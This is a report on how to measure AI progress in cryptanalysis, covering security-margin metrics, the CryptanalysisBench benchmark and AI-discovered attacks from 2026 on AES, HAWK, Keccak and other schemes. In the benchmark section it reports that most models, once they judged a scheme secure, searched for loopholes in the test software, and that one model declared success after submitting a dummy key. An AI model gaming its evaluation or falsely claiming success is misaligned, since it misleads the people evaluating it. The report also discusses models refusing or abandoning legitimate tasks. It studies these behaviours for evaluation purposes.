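The security margin uses the share of a cipher's rounds that attacks reach, which makes ciphers with different numbers of rounds easier to compare. Counting rounds alone would make an attack on 124 rounds of Katan seem 18 times as great an achievement as an attack on seven rounds of AES. However, the share depends on the total number of rounds, which reflects how cautious the designers were. The hash function KangarooTwelve uses the same core operation as SHA-3 but runs it for 12 rounds instead of 24. Its designers noted that the best collision attacks on that operation reached six rounds, which is 25% of SHA-3 and 50% of KangarooTwelve. If the makers of ChaCha took Aumasson's advice to use fewer rounds, the share that attackers reach would rise from 35% to 88% without any new cryptanalysis.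 The share also counts every round of a cipher equally, even though some are harder to break than others, and for AES-128 it has not risen since 2000.

Measuring an attack's computation in bits, at a fixed number of rounds, does show the improvements, but a bit doesn't always represent the same amount of research progress either. Nasr and Carlini's main idea lets the attacker avoid guessing one byte of the key, which divides the number of guesses by 256, saving eight bits. A similar idea in the 2010 attack had saved another eight. In a cipher that works on 4-bit pieces, such as Present, an equally clever idea of this kind would save four. The bits also don't show how much work it took to keep the saving. Nasr and Carlini report that the obvious way to do the new calculation used as much computation as the idea saved, so the attack was faster only after several further improvements.

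A more serious drawback of counting only time is that it leaves out the data an attack needs. The 2026 attack still needs 2^105 chosen plaintexts, and *An improved attack on 7-round AES* points out that data therefore still dominates its complexity. Encrypting those plaintexts takes at least 10,000 times as many encryptions as are counted in the attack's time. Sun and colleagues include the encryption of the data in the time of their attacks. By that convention, the 2026 attack would take 2^105, while the version of the 2013 attack that needs 2^97 data would take about 2^99, so the new attack would not be a record. It is still an advance at a fixed amount of data, but a score in bits needs to be accompanied by the data and memory requirements.

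The highest round that an attack can break in practice avoids most of these arguments, because someone can run the attack and see whether it works. *Implementation and Improvement of the Partial Sum Attack on 6-round AES* (Aldà, Aragona and colleagues, 2014) reports a full implementation for six rounds. However, this score is even less sensitive than the share of rounds. Reaching seven would require an attack with complexity at least 29 bits lower than that of the July 2026 attack, and a system could make several major discoveries toward that without changing its score. The score can also rise without any research because, as Aumasson points out, computation keeps getting cheaper. An attack that takes 2^62 time today may be practical in a few years.

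The number of years since the last human advance is meant to measure difficulty directly. A record that has stood for 13 years seems harder to beat than one that has stood for two. This would correct for the difference between famous and obscure ciphers if people had kept trying to beat the records, but often they haven't. Aumasson wrote in 2020 that cryptanalysts seemed to have given up on finding collisions in SHA-256, and a long gap of that kind is little evidence of how hard the next step is. The score also depends on what counts as an advance. Sun and colleagues list a 2021 attack on seven-round AES-128 that is slower than the one from 2013 but needs only 2^72 memory instead of 2^98. If saving memory counts, the gap before 2026 shrinks from 13 years to five.

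The events of July 2026 make the 13-year gap look even less impressive. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced the model's attack on 28 July. The next day, Bao and colleagues submitted a paper improving the same 2013 attack to the preprint archive of the International Association for Cryptologic Research. One day is hardly enough to develop and write up such a result, so the two teams probably worked independently. Both exploit the fact that the substitution table in AES is built from multiplicative inverses. Bao and colleagues write that the usefulness of this structure for such attacks had "surprisingly remained unexamined". The record seems to have lasted partly because nobody had studied how this structure could help an attack, and at least one human team was about to break it anyway.

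Bits at a fixed number of rounds are the most informative of the four scores for tracking AI systems, provided that each result is compared with earlier attacks on the same cipher, in the same setting and with the same data. This means giving up a single scale for all ciphers, so a gain of nine bits on AES could not be measured against a gain of two rounds on AEGIS-128L.

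## Testing models on weakened ciphers

Published records are awkward for comparing AI systems because they come from researchers who chose their own ciphers, attack settings and deadlines. A benchmark's designers fix those choices in advance. They remove some of a cipher's rounds, define what counts as a win, limit the attacker's time and hardware, and give every model the same task. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, which is a cruder measure than a security margin, but nobody can change the rules afterwards to suit the result.

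*CryptanalysisBench* is the most thorough test of this kind so far. The Hacker News (2026) gives its release date as 20 July 2026, eight days before Anthropic announced the attack on seven-round AES-128. The benchmark tested Claude Mythos 5, an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind that attack. Anthropic worked on the benchmark with university researchers to make it easier for others to study how well language models do cryptanalysis.

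### Puzzles and planted flaws

Earlier tests mostly used toy ciphers or deliberately planted flaws. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), Maskey, Zhu and Naseem gave seven language models encrypted text and asked for the originals. The ciphers included pencil-and-paper systems such as Rail Fence and Playfair. Each answer could have at most 1,536 tokens (short chunks of text), which leaves little room for reasoning. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) has 2,358 decryption problems using nine algorithms, some classical and some custom. A good score on either test shows that a model can decode messages, but it is weak evidence that the model could find a flaw in a modern cipher.

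Other tests are modeled on capture-the-flag contests, in which a puzzle's author hides a piece of text behind a deliberately weak system. The AICrypto benchmark combines such puzzles with multiple-choice questions. Human experts solved 81.2% of the puzzles they tried, while the best model, a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 55.3%. Models have improved since then. GPT-5 took 35 minutes to solve a cryptography puzzle that only 32 of 368 human teams solved.

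Planted flaws have two drawbacks as a measure of research. The puzzle's designer has made sure that a solution can be found, and real ciphers come with no such assurance. Models can also learn how such puzzles are usually made. *Random-Crypto* generates them automatically, with 5,000 for training and 50 human-checked ones for testing. Training raised the share of puzzles that one small model solved at least once in eight tries from 10% to 90%. Its most common answer was right only 14% of the time, up from 2%, so it became much better at solving puzzles occasionally but only a little more reliable.

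### Tasks and variants

*CryptanalysisBench* uses real designs instead. Its 191 tasks cover six families of cryptographic primitives, the basic components of secure systems, such as block ciphers and hash functions. Most of them come from four NIST competitions, which were for AES, SHA-3, lightweight cryptography for small devices, and post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. Every entry came with a public specification and a reference program, and other cryptographers had a reason to attack it.

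Tier 1 contains 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Tier 2 contains the remaining 142. Fluri and colleagues found published practical attacks on only four of these, and those attacks were too slow for Tier 1. The 142 appear to include the challenge set, because MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that later ran the benchmark, counts them as 135 schemes plus seven production-strength challenge ciphers. The seven are AES, ChaCha and five lighter ciphers.

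Each Tier 2 scheme comes in a full-strength version and three weakened ones, called easy, medium and hard. For AES and ChaCha, Fluri and colleagues used round counts common in the literature. For the other schemes, a language model proposed the reduced parameters. Many post-quantum schemes have no rounds, so weakening them means shrinking the underlying mathematical problem.

The variants extend the idea behind the security margin to schemes without rounds by testing how much a design must be weakened before an attack works. However, the three difficulty levels aren't comparable across schemes. Most models could break all three weakened versions of the hash function FSB, because the necessary computation was feasible even for the hard one. For another scheme, no one may be able to break even the easy version. Fluri and colleagues call the process "inherently approximate" and warn of plateaus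 where a better model would score no higher. Some reductions also introduced weaknesses absent from the original design, and exploiting those isn't evidence of skill at breaking the original.

### Checking a win

The agent is a language model that can run commands and write programs. It works inside a container, an isolated environment with its own files, and gets the scheme's source code, documentation and a small program for sending queries to the challenger. The challenger runs in a second container, where it generates the secret key, answers the queries the rules allow and keeps track of the game. The key never enters the agent's container, so the agent cannot read it from memory or disk.

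Most schemes have several security games, and the agent chooses which one to play. The goal of a game may be to recover the key, forge a message that passes an authenticity check, or find a collision in a hash function. Winning any game counts as a break, so part of the skill is picking the easiest. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on three Tier 1 schemes because it tried something harder than the forgery the other models managed.

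At the end, the agent submits a script that must carry out the whole attack by itself. The verifier runs the script in new games with new secrets, so a key the agent recovered while exploring is useless, and a script that worked only by luck in one session will probably fail.

Some games only require a guess. The attacker submits two messages, the challenger encrypts one of them, and the attacker says which. Guessing at random succeeds half the time, so the verifier plays 20 games and requires at least 17 wins. The probability of reaching 17 by luck is

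(1140 + 190 + 20 + 1) / 2^20 ≈ 0.13%,

where the four numbers count the ways to win 17, 18, 19 or all 20 games. The five models made roughly 6,000 attempts in the main experiment. If every one of those had submitted random guesses, about eight would have passed, so luck cannot explain many of the wins.

The rule often rejects weak but genuine attacks. A method that guesses correctly 75% of the time breaks a cipher by any cryptographer's definition, but it would reach 17 wins in only about 23% of tests. Playing more games would allow a lower required win rate with the same protection against luck, but the work of verification grows in proportion to the number of games.

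The agent had two hours to develop its attack, and the attack script had another two hours to run. The agent's container had eight processor cores, 20 GB of memory and 10 GB of storage. If each core managed 100 million encryptions a second, all eight could do about 2^42 encryptions in two hours. An attack that takes 2^50 time would therefore fail, even though a well-equipped laboratory could run it and it is well below the 2^60 that Fluri and colleagues treat as the limit of feasibility. The tasks also limited the number of queries, which ruled out some attacks that need a lot of data.

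### Success rates

Fluri and colleagues tested three Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the open-weight model GLM-5.2. Each model tried every task twice, and success in either run counted. The last column shows how many Tier 2 schemes each model broke in at least one version. The bottom row comes from a later experiment with a longer time limit.

| Model | Tier 1 | Easy | Medium | Hard | Full strength | Tier 2 schemes |
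|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 65.3% | 14.3% | 9.3% | 8.5% | 4.4% | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.5% | 22.1% | 13.6% | 7.0% | 5.9% | 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75.5% | 17.1% | 8.6% | 7.7% | 6.7% | 29 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.5% | 19.3% | 11.4% | 8.5% | 7.4% | 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 85.7% | 35.7% | 23.6% | 16.9% | 8.9% | 61 |
| Claude Mythos 5, 16 hours | 95.9% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 22.5% | 15.6% | 75 |

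The success rate falls as the schemes get stronger, as expected if the variants measure difficulty. Mythos 5 broke 35.7% of the easy versions in two hours but only 8.9% of the full-strength schemes. The decline is less regular for the weaker models. GLM-5.2 broke almost the same share of medium and hard versions, and Fluri and colleagues found that many of the breaks at the higher levels came from bugs in the reference programs. Adding rounds to a cipher usually doesn't remove such bugs.

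The percentages for the full-strength schemes correspond to only 6, 8, 9, 10 and 12 wins out of 135 schemes, excluding the seven challenge ciphers. Neighbouring models differ by only one or two wins, too few to rank them confidently. The easy versions separate the models much better, with 50 wins for Mythos 5 and 20 for GLM-5.2.

Tier 1 is easier to interpret but less informative about research. The five models each broke between 32 and 42 of its 49 schemes, and all five broke the same 24. The attacks are public, so a model may have remembered them. To check for this, Fluri and colleagues included one scheme, AIMer, for which an efficient attack appeared after the models' reported training data ended.

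The models differed more in finishing attacks than in finding weaknesses. On most of the Tier 1 schemes that a model failed to break, the record of its work shows that it had identified the right flaw, and often the intended attack. Some models then ran out of time while writing the attack program, or gave the problem to a general-purpose solver that never finished. Five Tier 1 schemes were broken only by Mythos 5, which succeeded by writing programs tailored to each problem.

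The same weakness appears with reduced-round ciphers, where the results can be compared directly with published attacks. Mythos 5 failed on four-round ChaCha after leaving the work to a general-purpose solver, although the best attack on five rounds takes only 2^16 time. Opus 4.8 repeatedly worked out a suitable approach to 18 rounds of Simon and then returned to the solver, although published attacks reach 23 rounds of the smallest version. On these two ciphers at least, the models were well behind published cryptanalysis, even though another Claude model improved the record on AES that summer.

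Many of the full-strength schemes may have no practical attack, so failure may be the correct result, and nobody knows how far 8.9% is from the highest possible score. The instructions nevertheless told every agent that an efficient attack on its target existed. After concluding that a scheme was secure, most models spent their remaining time looking for loopholes in the test software. Opus 4.8 was more likely to try a real attack and concede when it failed. A human reviewer would value that judgement, but it does not count towards the benchmark score.

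Only two of the 14 schemes that the models broke at full strength had a genuine design flaw. One was SpoC, an entry in the lightweight competition, for which Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found the same key-recovery attack. Earlier public work had produced only weaker results on reduced versions or attacks that needed large amounts of data. The other was the post-quantum scheme KINDI, where Mythos 5 exploited an error in a published security proof. Both flaws appear to have been previously unknown. These discoveries are more impressive than one would expect from the success rate, but neither involved breaking more rounds of a cipher.

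### Eight Claude models

Fluri and colleagues also ran Tier 1 on a series of Claude models of increasing ability.

| Claude model | Schemes broken, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 0 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 34 |
| Opus 4.7 | 34 |
| Opus 4.8 | 36 |
| Sonnet 5 | 37 |
| Mythos 5 | 42 |

The jump from 9 to 34 wins between two versions of Sonnet may reflect better programming more than a sudden gain in cryptanalytic ability. Sonnet 4.5 often identified the exact weakness and the intended attack, but then submitted a placeholder or a search too slow to finish. Its nine wins were all on schemes that every stronger Claude model also broke. Haiku 4.5 did worse because it barely engaged with the schemes. It tended to choose the hardest game available, ignore the source code and declare success after submitting something like a key of all zeros.

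After that jump, five models scored close together, breaking between 30 and 37 schemes. Opus 4.8 broke two more than Opus 4.7 overall but failed on three that the older model had broken, and Sonnet 5 failed on two that Sonnet 4.6 had broken. None of the five models in the main comparison broke Compact-LWE, but at least one model in this series did, so it must have been an older Claude model. Chance could therefore produce differences of two or three schemes.

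The best models also already score near the maximum on Tier 1. The tier separates models that can turn a known idea into a working attack from those that cannot, but it will be of little use for telling future models apart. Those models would have to be compared by their progress on the harder tiers, and Fluri and colleagues report this series only for Tier 1.

### Sixteen hours instead of two

Fluri and colleagues repeated the whole benchmark with Mythos 5, giving it 16 hours per task, to find out how much the two-hour limit mattered. It broke 47 of the 49 Tier 1 schemes, up from 42, and 75 Tier 2 schemes, up from 61. The number of individual versions of Tier 2 schemes it broke rose from 119 to 164. It broke 57 versions that it hadn't broken in two hours, but failed on 12 that it had. Fluri and colleagues attribute these losses to "single-sample noise", which suggests that they ran the 16-hour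 test only once. If so, the comparison understates the benefit of more time, because the two-hour figures count the better of two runs.

In about 49 of the 57 new wins, the two-hour run had already found the weakness, and it had often worked out the complete attack. The extra time went into finding a faster method, letting a search finish or debugging the program. For the post-quantum scheme DME, the shorter run had derived a formula that solved the problem but had not written the code, which took seconds to run once written. For another scheme, MQDSS, the shorter run had found only an attack that needed 45 processor-hours, more than the 16 that eight cores provide in two hours, while the longer run found an attack that was almost instant.

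Mythos 5 gained more from extra time than from being given the published attacks. Its total rose by five schemes when the time limit was raised from two hours to 16, but by only two when Fluri and colleagues supplied the published attacks for Tier 1 in a separate experiment. With the longer limit, it broke SIKE in almost nine hours, which no model had done in two. SIKE was also one of the few schemes it could not break when given the published attack.

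If the goal is to measure cryptanalytic insight, the two-hour score arguably understates Mythos 5, which had most of the necessary ideas and only needed more time to use them. But research also involves getting ideas to work, and a model that finishes in two hours what another finishes in 16 is better at this. The benchmark score reflects both abilities. In 386 tasks that Mythos 5 lost under both time limits, some attempts had produced a genuine collision or recovered a key but never packaged it as a working script. Modest human help might have turned those attempts into wins.

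Comparisons between models are unreliable unless the budgets match. With 16 hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke five more Tier 1 schemes, which equals its lead over GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 5 at two hours. Nobody knows what those two would have scored in 16 hours. A company could raise its model's score without improving the model by allowing more time, processors or attempts. To be usable, a score must be reported with all three limits. For example, Mythos 5 broke 42 of 49 schemes in the better of two runs, with two hours per task on eight cores.

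Even hours are an imperfect unit, since a model that produces text faster can do more in the same time. Fluri and colleagues warn that running too many tasks at once can overload the model provider's service, which slows the agents and may lower their scores. Tokens or dollars would be better measures of effort. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 plots performance against the amount of reasoning the model does, instead of giving a single score. A similar curve for cryptanalysis would show whether a model had reached its limit or was still finding attacks when time ran out.

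Research budgets are also much larger than those in the benchmark. The Hacker News reports that the AES attack used roughly a billion output tokens and cost about $100,000. A model's score after two or 16 hours may be a poor predictor of what it could find with that much effort.

### Attacks that nobody can run

The restriction to practical attacks matters most for the challenge set. To win at seven rounds of AES-128 on the test hardware, a model would have to reduce the work of the July 2026 attack by a factor of about 2^48. The benchmark would score the existing attack as a failure. Known methods could earn credit on AES for at most five or perhaps six rounds, which people reached decades ago.

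The test is objective because it leaves out the results that are hardest to judge. After the July announcement, the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote on his blog, Cryptography Engineering (2026), that "verifiability is now the bottleneck". Checking the AES attack took two researchers nearly a month, whereas the benchmark can check a practical attack in at most a few hours without human effort.

Fluri and colleagues suggest writing the security games in a proof system, which is software that checks every step of a mathematical argument. An agent could then prove that an attack works without running it. Each scheme would need a formal description, which is difficult to write. *CrypFormBench* (2026) tests how well language models produce such descriptions in seven verification languages, though it is meant for analysing the security of schemes rather than attacking them. A proof would also have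 to establish what resources an attack needs, which cryptographers often estimate using statistical assumptions they have tested on small cases but never proved.

Weakened ciphers can also serve as a check on the theory. In *Do Alice and Bob Dream of the Oracle?*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tell their AI agents at the outset how much computation is available. The agents must first design an attack that they can run within that limit on a reduced version of the cipher, and they move on to more rounds only after it works. Liu and colleagues argue that a successful run confirms the reasoning as well as the attack, so humans no longer need to check pages of algebra for mistakes.

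That argument is convincing for the version that the agents broke, but less so for the next one. A run on five rounds can expose a misreading of the cipher or a faulty probability estimate, but it cannot show that the same estimate holds for seven rounds, where the attack may depend on a property that the five-round run did not test. NIST made a similar point in 2000, when it called a cipher with fewer rounds a different algorithm. Liu and colleagues recognise some of this risk, and have separate agents rebuild each calculation without seeing the original code.

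### Models that refuse, and models nobody has tested

Fluri and colleagues could not test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 because safeguards in both models blocked the tasks. The table therefore compares the models that could be tested, rather than the best models available in July 2026. Mythos 5 leads by a wide margin, but two of its most likely rivals are missing. The team had access to Mythos 5 only through their collaboration with researchers at Anthropic, so outsiders without the same access cannot repeat the result.

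To prevent refusals, the benchmark's instructions explain at length that every scheme is public and every key artificial, and they compare an agent that refuses the task to a chemistry student who won't titrate an acid. The two missing models still refused. Scores may therefore depend on how well a prompt prevents refusals, which is unrelated to cryptanalytic skill.

Partial refusal may distort a score more than total refusal, which is easy to notice, because a model that stops halfway through an attack looks the same in the results as one that failed to find it. Liu and colleagues report that safeguards on commercial platforms frequently interrupted their agents in the middle of long derivations, and that open-weight models were much more reliable. Their paper argues for open tools, so they had a reason to emphasise the problem. Still, the interruptions were not confined to old models, since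 they used Claude Opus 5.5 and ChatGPT 6 Astra among others.

A measure that depends on cooperation may become less useful as models improve. Companies have the most reason to restrict cryptanalysis in models that are good at it, so a falling score could reflect stricter safeguards rather than weaker ability. Outside testers would need special access to tell the difference, and the company granting it would have an interest in the outcome.

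The July results probably understate what the best models can now do, given GPT-6 Astra's scores on other tests. OpenAI's announcement of the model highlights 98% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath and 100% on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, but no score for cryptanalysis. No comparable *CryptanalysisBench* score for a newer public model seems to have appeared by early December. The largest later test came in November 2026, when MiniMax ran an internal model on Tier 2 with the same setup as the original paper. MiniMax describes individual breaks, including several of full-strength schemes, but gives no success rate that could be added to the table. Repeating the original test with the same budget would be the simplest way to find out how much the July results understate current ability.

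## Attacks found in open-ended AI research, and how they were checked

Most of the AI attacks that cryptographers discussed in 2026 came from open-ended research rather than benchmarks. Researchers gave a model a cipher, the literature on it and days of computing time, and asked it to beat the best published attack. The results can be placed on the same scale as human ones, but because nobody fixed the rules beforehand, a reader also needs to know what people contributed and what evidence there is that the attack works.

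### Neural networks and Speck

Researchers used machine learning for cryptanalysis before language models could do any. Speck-32/64 is a small cipher with 22 rounds. In 2019, Aron Gohr trained neural networks to tell its output from random data and used them to recover the key of an 11-round version in about 2^38 time, compared with about 2^46 for the best earlier attack. By 2022, other researchers had used the same approach for the first practical attack on 13 rounds.

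The best attack on Speck-32/64 that Fluri and colleagues list reaches 14 rounds, so the networks made attacks more efficient without reducing the cipher's margin. They are also weak evidence of AI's ability to do research. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) separates this older approach, "ML cryptanalysis", from "AI cryptanalysis". In ML cryptanalysis, people train a network directly on samples of plaintexts, ciphertexts or keys to recover a key or recognise the cipher. In AI cryptanalysis, a language model can analyse the algorithm itself, propose a method and write the program. Gohr did these steps himself and used the network as one component of his attack.

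### Seven rounds of AES-128

Anthropic's July 2026 attack on AES-128 left its security margin at 30%, but with the same amount of data, the attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the 2013 attack it improves on.

Anthropic published its researcher's messages to the model, Claude Mythos Preview, with typos intact, so the human input is unusually easy to judge. The first runs achieved nothing because the model treated the task as hopeless. It reported that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence" and suggested a different target. The researcher replied that models tend to think such problems are impossible and need a good amount of prompting. The model then rewrote its own search software to look for new ideas and found some that would help against six rounds.

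The researcher next asked the model why it did not try seven rounds. Over the following three days, the model produced several hundred million tokens, and the researcher sent it three more substantive messages, telling it to look for new attacks instead of simple ones, refusing to let it switch to a different cipher, and finally repeating that nobody wanted "low hanging fruit". The central idea came after about three days, and a few more days of work turned it into the published attack.

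None of these messages contains any mathematics, which supports Anthropic's description of the discovery as almost entirely autonomous. But people chose the cipher and the number of rounds, built the software the model worked in, and kept it working when it would otherwise have stopped with a score of zero. *An improved attack on 7-round AES* also notes that the model did not decide on its own to study AES or to publish anything.

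The prompting is therefore part of the result. A researcher who gives the same encouragement to a model working on a target with no better attack will spend the money and find nothing, and cannot know in advance that no better attack exists. Anthropic reports that the successful AES project cost about $100,000, but estimating how often such projects succeed would also require knowing about the ones that failed.

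In a post to a cryptography mailing list under the subject line *Anthropic A.I. Model Finds Flaws in Tough-to-Crack Encryption Algorithms*, one writer accepted the attack as a real result for AI but argued that it would not be publishable if a human had done it. The writer compared it unfavourably with an older attack that takes about 2^100 on the full cipher. That appears to be the related-key attack on AES-256, so the two attacks are in different settings. Bao and colleagues submitted their own improvement the next day, so at least one human team evidently thought such a result was worth writing up.

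### LEA and Serpent

Anthropic then tried the model on other ciphers, and two of the results were much larger improvements, measured in bits, than the one on AES. LEA, a lightweight cipher in an international standard, has 24 rounds. The best earlier attack on 13 rounds needed 2^98 pairs of plaintexts and 2^86 work. Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that needs fewer than 2^30 plaintexts and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. If the computer has eight cores that each do 100 million encryptions a second, it can do about 2^41 encryptions in an hour. On that assumption, the attack time fell by about 45 bits, compared with eight to ten for AES.

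Yet this attack, too, covers the same 13 rounds as the one it replaces, and in July Anthropic had not yet worked out how it extends to 14. The margin therefore stays the same, even though the improvement turned an infeasible computation into an hour's work. The improvement would show up in the score for the most rounds attackable in practice.

The model also found a practical key-recovery attack on six of Serpent's 32 rounds. Earlier work on six rounds required more than 2^70 pairs of plaintexts and 2^90 decryptions. The new attack does not change the security margin of the version with a 128-bit key, which is 66% because Nguyen, Wu and Wang published a theoretical attack on 11 rounds in 2011. Cryptanalysts get credit for reaching more rounds, so it is possible that few of them tried to make the six-round attack practical.

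Anthropic also mentions gains of less than a factor of ten on the cipher Salsa20 and the hash functions Poseidon and SHA-1. It postponed publishing the full details of all these follow-up results, including those on LEA and Serpent, until it had investigated them further. They are therefore less well documented than the AES attack, even though they are easier to test.

### HAWK, which has no rounds

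The other main result of July concerns HAWK, a digital signature scheme, which is a method for proving who sent a message. HAWK is a candidate in the third round of a NIST competition for signatures that quantum computers could not forge. It does not repeat a round the way a cipher does, so it has no security margin in the sense used here, and the result cannot be placed on the scale.

HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Mythos Preview found a better attack in about 60 hours, again for roughly $100,000, by exploiting a previously unknown symmetry in the mathematics behind the scheme. The expected work needed to recover a key for the smallest version, HAWK-256, fell from 2^64 to 2^38. The larger versions remain impractical to attack, but HAWK would need keys twice as long to regain its original security, which would make it less compact and so weaken its main attraction.

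Measured in bits, the attack's saving is 26 for HAWK-256. But Anthropic describes the attack as halving the effective key size, so the saving should grow with key size, and the number of bits depends on which version of HAWK is used.

People were somewhat more involved here than with AES. One researcher, who knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography, worked with the model over a week, mostly advising on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software libraries to use for checking. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One rejected the decisive idea as infeasible, and another then showed that it worked.

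Cryptographers generally took the attack on HAWK more seriously than the one on AES. Saarinen's talk in August has a section called "Rise and fall of HAWK" but none on AES. This is because nobody needs to do anything differently after a faster attack on seven-round AES, whereas NIST was still deciding whether to standardise HAWK. The Hacker News reports that HAWK was still a third-round candidate on 29 July, the day after the announcement. A scale that counts rounds does not measure the HAWK attack, even though it had greater consequences.

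### Keccak and AES as a hash function

The largest later set of results came on 20 November, when Liu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in China, released 13 practical attacks on reduced-round hash functions. Eight target Keccak, the design behind SHA-3, and five target hash functions built from AES-128. The attacks find collisions or, in three cases, preimages (inputs that produce a given output), and none recovers a key.

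The most prominent attack is a collision for six rounds of a version of Keccak with an 800-bit internal state, half the standard size. Keccak's designers have offered this as a public challenge since 2011. A generic search would take about 2^80 time, and the new attack takes about 2^49.5.

The six-round collision on the 800-bit version of Keccak goes one round further than earlier collisions on that version, which had stopped at five of 22 rounds. This lowers the margin from 77% to 73%. The designers note that the smaller versions are harder to break because they leave the attacker fewer choices. On the full-width version, however, somebody had already submitted a six-round collision in February 2017, according to the Keccak Team's *The Keccak Crunchy Crypto Collision and Pre-image Contest*. A table with one row for Keccak would therefore show no progress, although the new result solved a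 challenge that had been open for 15 years.

The model-written attack on six rounds of the full-width version takes about 2^38.5 time, down from about 2^50. It produced collisions in under three minutes.

Liu and colleagues used a single laptop to find a collision for a hash function built on seven-round AES-128. Their attack takes 2^32 time, compared with 2^56 for the best earlier attack of this type. The batch of computation that found the collision lasted 9.2 seconds, and the whole search covered about ten billion pairs of inputs. This could truthfully be called a practical attack on seven rounds of AES-128, but it has almost nothing in common with Anthropic's seven-round attack, which takes at least 2^89. A hash function has no secret key, and in this type of attack the attacker even picks the value from which the hashing starts. The 57-bit difference between the two attacks is therefore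 not a measure of AI progress over the four months between them.

In that setting, the most rounds attackable in practice rose from six to seven, and two related settings had their first practical attack on six rounds. The seven-round collision did not raise the highest number of rounds reached by any attack, because the 2^56 attack already covered seven.

Liu and colleagues used about a dozen models, both open-weight and proprietary, and estimated that running them cost under $1,000 for all 13 results, excluding the processor clusters that carried out the heaviest searches. Anthropic spent $100,000 on each of its two main attacks. The difference suggests that the cost of a result depends as much on the target and the people involved as on the model.

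Anthropic says that the researchers who checked its AES attack were not experts in cryptography, whereas the Tsinghua group includes Xiaoyun Wang, whose collisions broke the hash function MD5, and Hongbo Yu, who shares the credit for the Keccak contest's best preimage attack, from October 2025. The group chose the exact targets, supplied the computers and, by its own account, otherwise stepped in only occasionally, when an approach stalled. Choosing a target that is difficult enough to be significant but still breakable takes a lot of knowledge, which would not appear in a log of prompts.

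In one of those interventions, a researcher lied to the models, which had concluded after three phases of work on the 800-bit challenge that six rounds could not be solved. The researcher told them that there was definitely a method because somebody else had "already done six rounds", but nobody had published such a solution. The model then questioned one of its assumptions and found the attack. Liu and colleagues have since replaced such tricks with a standing instruction to act as though a solution exists, and with a separate agent that challenges claims that an approach cannot work.

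As in the AES project, a capable model gave up too early, and a person who contributed no mathematics made it continue. This limits what the results can show about unsupervised research, because judging which problems are worth another week is a large part of research. It also means that earlier failures by the same models may have been due more to giving up than to a lack of ability.

### MiniMax's round record

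MiniMax published its report on the same day. Most of its findings concern old NIST candidates, which the company's unnamed internal model broke at full strength. The model found collisions on all rounds of Blender-256, a SHA-3 candidate, in 0.36 to 2.3 seconds, which reduced the margin to zero. Earlier models had only exploited bugs in Blender's program. MiniMax's model also produced collisions for Waterfall-256, another candidate, in 0.045 seconds, where previously published attacks had been only theoretical. It recovered an equivalent secret key for the post-quantum scheme ROLLO-I-128 in about six seconds.

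Some of the other breaks exploit coding errors rather than flaws in a scheme's design. The official code for the signature scheme DRS had one ampersand where two were needed, and the model used the mistake to forge signatures. Finding such errors is useful, but it doesn't show how hard the mathematics is to break.

The finding most directly relevant to the scale is also the hardest to place on it. The summary at the start of MiniMax's report mentions "extending the highest number of attacked rounds on a recent block cipher", but names neither the cipher nor the number of rounds. Sina's *MiniMax公布AI4S研究成果* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, repeats the claim without these details. A table of margins would need both, along with the attack's setting, its complexity and the previous record.

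TechNode's *MiniMax publishes AI-discovered cryptographic attacks with papers and code* (2026) confirms that MiniMax released papers and code, and Sina adds that MiniMax invited cryptographers to test them. If the attack is practical, running the code would show whether it works. Its importance is less certain, because a recent cipher has had little time to attract attacks, so the record may have been easy to beat, and MiniMax chose which record to report.

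### The results on one scale

The table leaves out MiniMax's block cipher for lack of numbers. It gives the time of each attack unless it says otherwise.

| Target and goal | Rounds | Before | After | Main human input | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AES-128, key recovery | 7 of 10 | 2^99 | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | Target and encouragement | Tests of parts |
| LEA, key recovery | 13 of 24 | 2^86 | Under an hour | Not described | Run on random keys |
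| Serpent-128, key recovery | 6 of 32 | 2^90 | Practical | Not described | Details postponed |
| HAWK-256, key recovery | None | 2^64 | 2^38 | Project management | Run in full |
| Keccak, 800-bit version, collision | 6 of 22 | 2^80.3 | 2^49.5 | Target and one false hint | Published collision |
| AES-128 as a hash function, collision | 7 of 10 | 2^56 | 2^32 | Target | Published collision |

Only the 800-bit Keccak result reached one more round than the best earlier attack on the same target. The other attacks covered no more rounds than earlier ones but had lower complexity. Reported by security margin alone, these results would show little progress in 2026.

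### Checking an attack by running it

Anyone can test a practical key-recovery attack by running it on a fresh random key, much as the benchmark's verifier does, so the check requires very little trust. A 128-bit key is almost impossible to guess, so a single success is nearly conclusive evidence that the method works on at least some keys. Anthropic tested its LEA attack this way and is much more confident in it than in its AES attack. It also released code that runs the HAWK attack, and HAWK's designers helped verify the result before the announcement.

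A successful run does not show how often an attack works or exactly how much data it needs. Anthropic found that some LEA keys are harder to recover than others, and had not determined the attack's exact data requirement. Repeated runs on random keys can be used to estimate the success rate. If an attack recovers all 50 of 50 random keys, for instance, its true success rate is very probably at least 94%, because an attack with a lower rate would recover all 50 less than 5% of the time.

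Collisions are even easier to check, because anyone can hash the two published messages and compare the outputs. Liu and colleagues published 25 such examples for their 13 results, and a short script verifies any of them in under a tenth of a second. For the 800-bit Keccak challenge, the collision also proves that a shortcut exists, because nobody could have performed the 2^80 computations that a generic search requires.

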